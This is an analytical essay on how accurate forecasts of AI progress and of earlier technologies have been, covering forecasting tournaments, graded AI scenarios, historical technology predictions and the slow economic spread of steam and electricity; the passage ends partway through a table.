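An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

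- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both groups would have scored much better by flipping a coin. But one question can't show that a forecaster has bad judgment, because about one in 12 events with an 8.6% chance should happen. Over many such questions, a forecaster whose 8.6% was accurate would have an average Brier score of about 0.08. The two groups' Brier scores are also similar, although the experts gave the outcome almost four times as much probability. Some contests therefore use a score based on the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

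A plain hit rate is much less informative. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because it attached no probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good, which depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the actual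 outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

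In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra described a contest from mid-2021 in which superforecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by June 2022. They thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best score reached 50%. The tournament closed four months after that warning, and superforecasters still expected too little progress. The four misses in the table are less damning than they look, because they aren't independent and all follow from language models improving faster than people expected.

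Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not cautious about every technology. For instance, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This gives some support to relying on scaling trends, as many AI forecasters do, at least over two or three years. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, neither of which describes AI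 well.

### Contests on AI alone

Open Philanthropy paid for a separate tournament on Metaculus, with 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus users underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that difference could have been due to chance.

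Prieto doubts that these results show AI doing well on tests but disappointing in the world. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences fall. The forecasts were also not very good. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all its questions of the same type, using a logarithmic score on which spreading probability evenly earns zero.

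For the next test, AI Digest asked 421 people who follow AI closely to predict its progress in 2025. Most were junior AI professionals recruited through X and a newsletter, and half of the group expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Level when forecasting began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
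| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

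The forecasters did well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and it then grew 4.8-fold. Even if the forecasters had known the correct starting rate and expected it to triple, they would have predicted only $19 billion.

The forecasters' predictions about danger were of mixed accuracy. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many had expected models to give little help to people without expertise.

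### How LEAP's panelists did

Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and scored his own and other panelists' forecasts in October 2026. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

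Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath suggest that AI progress can sometimes be predicted. AI Digest's respondents predicted the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, though most of them answered months before LEAP's panelists. The panelists had more recent evidence, but most expected a score below 32% even at the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents probably did better because they were more confident that the trend would continue. Todd says he wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

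His other forecasts were more accurate. He expected an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most people expected, and by October that looked about right. He might have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by then, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

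Todd also suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. This correction is useful, but he derived it from the same 18 months of forecasts that it describes, so it hasn't been tested independently.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI solved its first in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

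Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of finding a solution by 2054, about 30 years away, but it took 21 months. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year that AI hadn't yet found one, their forecast implied a chance of about 4% by September 2026. One such miss could be chance, but together with the earlier misses on mathematics it suggests that their view of the field was wrong.

The date is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The same researchers put HLMI at 2042, so as a group they expected machines to do every job better than people, including a mathematician's, and then take another 12 years to solve a famous problem. Many of them probably hadn't thought about the two questions together.

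Very few people predicted this advance. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off." He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that requires an insight. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. They were right about that, but an unpredictable event can also come early. In this case, steady work on general AI models produced the insight.

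Mathematics is an unusually favorable field for AI because its questions are precise, computers can check many of the proofs, and progress doesn't require building a laboratory or persuading customers. Researchers whose forecast was off by nearly three decades in mathematics may therefore not be as wrong about robots that do plumbing.

### Forecasts that came too early

Several well-known people made the opposite mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Software can read some kinds of scan very well, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, compare them with a patient's history, and take legal responsibility for the result.

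Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, but it has expanded only a few cities at a time.

Dario Amodei's best-known miss came in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in 12. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the 90% figure probably hadn't been reached even at Anthropic. The forecast would be much further off if it meant the whole software industry. The post interprets his wording as a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42.

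Later evidence conflicts. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). But the company's own figure for May was over 80% of the code it merged into its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The second figure is more precise and probably more reliable. By that figure, Anthropic was at or near Amodei's 90% after 14 months instead of six, which fits Todd's rule. The rest of the industry may have been far behind.

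The share of code AI writes is also a weak measure of how much it contributes. When Redwood Research checked, AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, but employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

A more important forecast from Anthropic is still open. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, gave this about a 6% chance and proposed calling it false if AI still couldn't automate AI research by July 2027. The post estimated that AI would need to complete most two-week engineering tasks inside the company by June 2026 to be on schedule. AI looks well behind that schedule, given that OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of much shorter research tasks in October.

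But the skeptical forecast was too slow. The post extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and predicted a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded both in METR's spring measurements. This evidence suggests that progress has been slower than Anthropic's schedule but faster than the old trend.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because its predictions include numbers and dates. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each quantity was moving with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

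| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives 0.75. They preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. A pace measured over a few months is also very sensitive to short delays. The scenario had the leading company's value reach $500 billion about two months after publication, but it took about six, so a delay of only four months gives a pace of one third.

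If progress continued at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August, AI Futures raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because AI Futures dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one it missed on SWE-Bench. But revenue was clearly ahead of the scenario by then. The scenario predicted that the largest company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

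The biggest errors were about people and governments. The scenario predicted that AI would become a much larger public issue, but the survey it relied on showed no increase. The authors suspect the survey was a poor measure, since people do seem to talk about AI more. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. It was more accurate about Chinese models, which it predicted would be about six months behind. The actual gap was about seven months.

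The slowest-moving quantity in the August grading was the speedup that AI gives to AI research. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters judged that a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. AI's effect on research probably did grow in that time, but much of the change in assessment must come from new information about something nobody had measured well. Grades based on such a quantity can easily change again, and the forecasters are also grading themselves.

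### Are capabilities underestimated and effects overestimated?

Many people sum up this record by saying forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effect on the world. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models get more impressive as fast as optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict."

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in language, programming and mathematics, but less often in other abilities. According to Planned Obsolescence, researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected faster progress in robotics and game playing than occurred. AI Digest's respondents made roughly accurate forecasts for most benchmarks.

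The second half has less support. Revenue is a real-world effect, and nearly everyone underestimated it, including people who expected HLMI by 2030. LEAP's panelists also slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. They mostly expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

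The clearest overestimates are the predictions about radiologists and self-driving cars. People remember them because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. But like the errors in *AI 2027* about China and public opinion, they involved outcomes that depended on regulators, institutions, physical equipment or what ordinary people cared about. Revenue could grow faster because a company can sell a better model to millions of customers as soon as it is ready.

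A better summary might therefore be that forecasters underestimate what developers can improve and sell as software, and overestimate how quickly everything else will respond. This summary fits these cases well, but it was drawn from them, so it needs testing on forecasts that nobody has scored yet. Forecasts of productivity and employment would be particularly useful, because few predictions of large effects there have reached their target dates.

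### Does accuracy over one year carry over to twenty?

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether the people who did best on short-term questions also shared a view of the long term, which would make that view more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. Similarly, in AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made predictions about 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later.

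Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree completely about how well the scores reflect real work, and no forecast of the scores will settle that disagreement.

Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts looking about two years ahead were no worse than those looking less than a year ahead, but this is little evidence about forecasts looking 20 years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He learned little from them, mainly because most were too vague to check and few gave probabilities.

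Long-range answers may also be less considered than short-range ones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The figure for the same event by 2100 was 3%, even though a later deadline can't make the event less likely. Contests also can't pay people for being right about 2100, so this one rewarded forecasters for matching other skilled forecasters, which encourages careful thought but could also encourage agreement.

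The tournament's next results will come in 2030, and one question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If Bostrom says yes, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should put 90% of their trust in the experts. If he says no, the superforecasters' share should rise only slightly, to about 52%.

Short-term results are most informative when they test a step in the argument for a long-term forecast. In 2022, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Anyone who expected AGI to arrive late because they thought companies would spend little on training then had a good reason to change their mind, seven years before 2030.

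## How accurate have long-range forecasts of other technologies been?

Hardly any AI forecasts that gave probabilities are at least 20 years old, but many old forecasts of other technologies have passed their target dates. Researchers who scored them found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how strictly the judges graded.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

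In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for a baffling one. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. A blogger at Hinesight, surprised by the low figure, regraded the list himself and got similar results.

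The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives came near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with half or less in every other field. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to follow in computing and communication, because both were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967.

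Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the 100 forecasts on their main list. This statement is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, interpreted it using their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows for probabilities up to 83%, so the forecasts on the main list should have had higher probabilities than that. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

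### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

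Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger study of only long-range forecasts, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). The study took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 reports on technology, population, energy and the economy, and determined the outcomes of 435. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of those (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones, the lowest of any category. In Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 of 32 forecasts succeeded.

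Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were counted as correct as often as those looking ten years ahead, but the scoring rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. Equal hit rates are what one would expect if errors grew in proportion to the horizon.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favorable result. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. Average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Albright found the same divide.

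These graders were much more lenient. A technology counted if any country had a tested prototype, an experimental deployment or a product for sale, however early it had appeared. Graders could also give partial credit. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction, which could have lowered the score as easily as raised it. But they also threw out statements too vague to grade, and they didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they consider a more serious limitation. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts can help guide long-term research spending.

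The 76% and 14% figures are for different kinds of forecast. Predicting whether a technology will exist by a date decades away is much easier than predicting when it will first appear.

### Were the science-fiction writers any good?

Holden Karnofsky wanted evidence on people who hadn't become famous for being right, so he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and rated each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

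The counts below come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and cover predictions looking at least 30 years ahead. The last column adds a stricter rate, which treats the middle category as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
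| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive, such as Asimov's in 1964 that people in 2014 would read documents and book passages on their telephone screens. But most of the predictions had no date, so Arb's staff assigned them their author's average horizon. Only 18 of the clearly right or wrong predictions were difficult, about technology itself and firmly dated, and 11 of those were right.

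Karnofsky calls the overall record fine. He thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right and look foolish mainly because they sounded so sure. He argues that the three writers put little effort into their predictions, while people who forecast transformative AI today weigh evidence and practice estimating probabilities. Even if modern forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he thinks his claim about the most important century deserves serious attention.

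The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about a different group, the futurists listed on Wikipedia. He graded predictions strictly as written and found Ray Kurzweil right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others were too vague to score or had predicted too far ahead. He found better forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50% and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who knew their fields in detail and studied their own mistakes. But he picked them from memory, which favors people he remembered as right.

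Luu also reviewed Karnofsky's evidence. His main objections are that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb's graders marked some statements right that could hardly have been wrong, such as a prediction that something "may well" happen. The first objection seems to matter less than it sounds, since counting the table's whole middle category as wrong lowers each writer's score by less than ten points. The second could matter more, but measuring its effect would require regrading hundreds of predictions.

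Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil. Karnofsky cites a study in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Of all their votes, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false." Luu objects that volunteers skipped questions at will, and instead averages the ratings for each prediction, which leaves only three of 105 as "true." The objection to the 12% is fair, but averaging also cuts the share of flatly false predictions to about 30%, because it pulls every disputed rating toward the middle.

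Luu's strongest point is that thousands of hours of work can make a forecast clearer without making it more accurate if a key input is a guess. Adding probabilities doesn't fix this. His example is the biological anchors forecast, in which the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% if computing stops getting cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing is free. He argues that the authors had no expert basis for choosing a value in between. Karnofsky is still right that people sometimes foresee important technologies decades ahead, but we can't infer from a hit rate of about 40% on Asimov's or Clarke's predictions how likely a particular prediction about AI is to come true.

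### Trends against experts

Several of these studies favor extrapolation over expert opinion. These are Mullins's results for the methods with more than ten forecasts.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

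The choice of document or subject could account for most of the large gap between the top and bottom rows. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, whose hit rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

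Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 extension of that work to 1,055 verified forecasts, in which numerical trends again performed best. But *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else.

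Extrapolating from past trends has also produced wrong forecasts. The economist John Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who had projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred, as the Hudson Institute did. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Kurzweil extrapolated constantly and, by Luu's count, was usually wrong. In 2001 he said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but it was rising by about 0.3 years worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States.

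### Measuring how wrong a trend can be

In 2016 J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond of the University of Oxford used the past costs of 53 technologies to estimate how far a technology's cost is likely to deviate from an extrapolated trend. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by the same average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are never undone, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

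In the simplest version, with independent shocks, a forecast *T* years ahead has a typical error of

*K* × √(*T* + *T*²/*n*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock and *n* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast.

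Suppose a technology's log cost falls by 0.10 a year on average, typical shocks are 0.15, and there are 20 years of data.

| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range of one typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–106% |
| 10 | 37% | 21–66% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–35% |

After 20 years, the top of the forecast cost range is almost seven times the bottom, but even the top is far below today's cost. A forecast can therefore be useful for predicting whether costs will rise or fall, even when it is imprecise about how much.

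Farmer and Lafond tested a fuller version, in which one year's shock partly carries into the next, by making forecasts from many past dates using only the data available at each. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicted. However, they left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so the method can be used to project an existing trend but not to predict whether a new technology will start to get cheaper.

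### The long underestimate of solar power

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert judgment with models that extrapolate from earlier costs. They collected experts' probability ranges for the costs of six energy technologies, generated ranges from the models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

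Solar power is the clearest case of forecasts underestimating progress. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues, including Farmer, gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of about 23%, while the real fall was about 80%. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's main scenarios also showed yearly solar installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios describe the results of given policies and aren't forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

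These experts had seen solar prices fall for decades and assumed that the decline would slow sharply. Some caution was reasonable, since German subsidies and Chinese mass production drove much of the decline and could have stopped. But a projection that allowed for the earlier trend to continue would have been much more accurate.

### "Too cheap to meter" and the networked computer

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter." Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted home computers. He also extended six years of data to forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run the Pentagon's computing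 research office, expected that within a few years people would communicate better through computers than face to face.

| | Nuclear electricity | Computers and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right: a full-scale US plant opened in 1957 | Right: the Pentagon's network began running in 1969 |
| Cost | Wrong: US construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s | Right about the direction, though Moore slowed his doubling time to two years in 1975 |
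| Timing | Power plants came quickly, nearly free power never did | Right for a few researchers, about 30 years early for most people |
| Social effect | Wrong: a useful power source, but not an age of abundance | Mixed: right about online communities, too hopeful about happiness |

Strauss was right about the physics, which was already understood, but he was wrong about the cost, and he had no commercial plant to learn from. Uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the money goes into building the plant, and even free power would need wires, which cost money, to deliver it. By the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had only about 100.

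In the same speech, Strauss predicted longer lives and an end to great famines. Life expectancy has risen and famine deaths have fallen greatly, so a lenient grader might count both predictions as correct, even though nuclear power had little to do with either change.

Licklider and Taylor foresaw the social effects of computer networks more clearly than most forecasters. They expected communities to form around shared interests instead of location, and worried that a network open only to a favored few would widen inequality. More generally, Wise found that Americans' predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than their predictions of the technology itself.

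### How often do trends jump?

A trend forecast can also fail because progress leaps ahead of the trend. In 2020 AI Impacts published a search for such leaps in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of travel. It measured each leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced leaps of more than a century, including the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the discovery in 1987 of a superconductor that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

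These large jumps appeared in about a third of the trends, and the average trend had roughly a 0.1% chance of one in any year. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected had jumps.

A sudden advance in a technology may be large on one measure and barely visible on another. Atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Similarly, an AI could suddenly become able to do a job but still cost more than the person who does it now.

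### What the record leaves out

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but can't be checked because nobody kept the data. Mullins couldn't verify 326 of the 761 forecasts. The hit rate was 35% among the rest, and could be anywhere from 20% to 63% across all 761, depending on how many of the unverified forecasts came true.

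The forecasts that researchers grade are unrepresentative. People remember Kahn and Wiener because their book was famous and Strauss because he was so wrong, while thousands of dull predictions have disappeared. Nobody asked informed people in 1967 how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations seemed, so we can't tell which of the correct forecasts took any foresight. Few forecasters gave probabilities or had reason to think that anyone would check their predictions.

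### What carries over to AI

Forecasts of information technology have been more accurate than forecasts of physical technology. This is the most consistent finding across different judges and periods, and both Albright's panel and the Army's scientists reached it. It gives some support to forecasts of what AI software will be able to do, and less to forecasts of robots or of a transformed economy.

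Errors in timing should carry over to AGI forecasts as well. If a forecast puts AGI 15 years away, the 30% rule would count any arrival within a nine-year window as a success. About two-thirds of the long-range forecasts that Mullins checked missed windows of that kind. A forecaster who gives a much narrower range is claiming to be more accurate than almost anyone in these studies.

Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how quickly confidence in an AI trend should fall as forecasts look further ahead. With about seven years of data, as in METR's time-horizon series, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about 4.6 times that of a one-year forecast, even if the trend never changes. But the formula doesn't determine which time horizon would amount to AGI. Solar forecasters didn't have this problem because they were predicting the price of panels, which was clearly defined.

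The hit rates don't apply to forecasts of advanced AI, because few of these lists included anything as ambitious as a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work.

These cases also don't test the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Solar panels, for example, can't be used to design better ones. Computers come closest, because engineers have used them to design chips for decades, and over that time the number of components on a chip took longer to double. But people were still doing most of the research, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that AI will do most of it.

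## How long have past technologies taken to change economies, and is AI faster?

A forecaster can correctly predict what a machine will do but expect its economic effects decades too early. Someone first has to turn the invention into a reliable product. Buyers then have to be able to afford it and learn to use it, and firms often have to reorganize before they gain much. Economists have studied these delays most closely for general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which start out crude and end up being used almost everywhere.

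### Electric motors in factories

Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, and generating stations opened in New York and London within about three years. Yet according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of US homes had electric light around 1900, and motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David compared this delay with the computer's to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

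In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. History News Network describes buildings several floors high around the engine, with every belt running at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, even if that was a bad place for the work.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained almost nothing. Some then gave each group of machines its own motor. The large gains came with "unit drive," a small motor on every machine. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that architects could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts and design lighter, single-story factories, where managers arranged the machines in the order of the work. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the whole change to 1880–1930.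 Electric drive saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater benefit was more output from the same workers and equipment.

Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first generating stations opened, partly because factory owners had little reason to tear down a working factory for a better layout.

### Steam's slow start

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but between 1800 and 1830 extra steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) calculates this by multiplying steam's share of national income, about 0.4%, by the growth in steam power per worker, 3.9% a year. Its full estimates also count cheaper steam power and, from 1830, railways.

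| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
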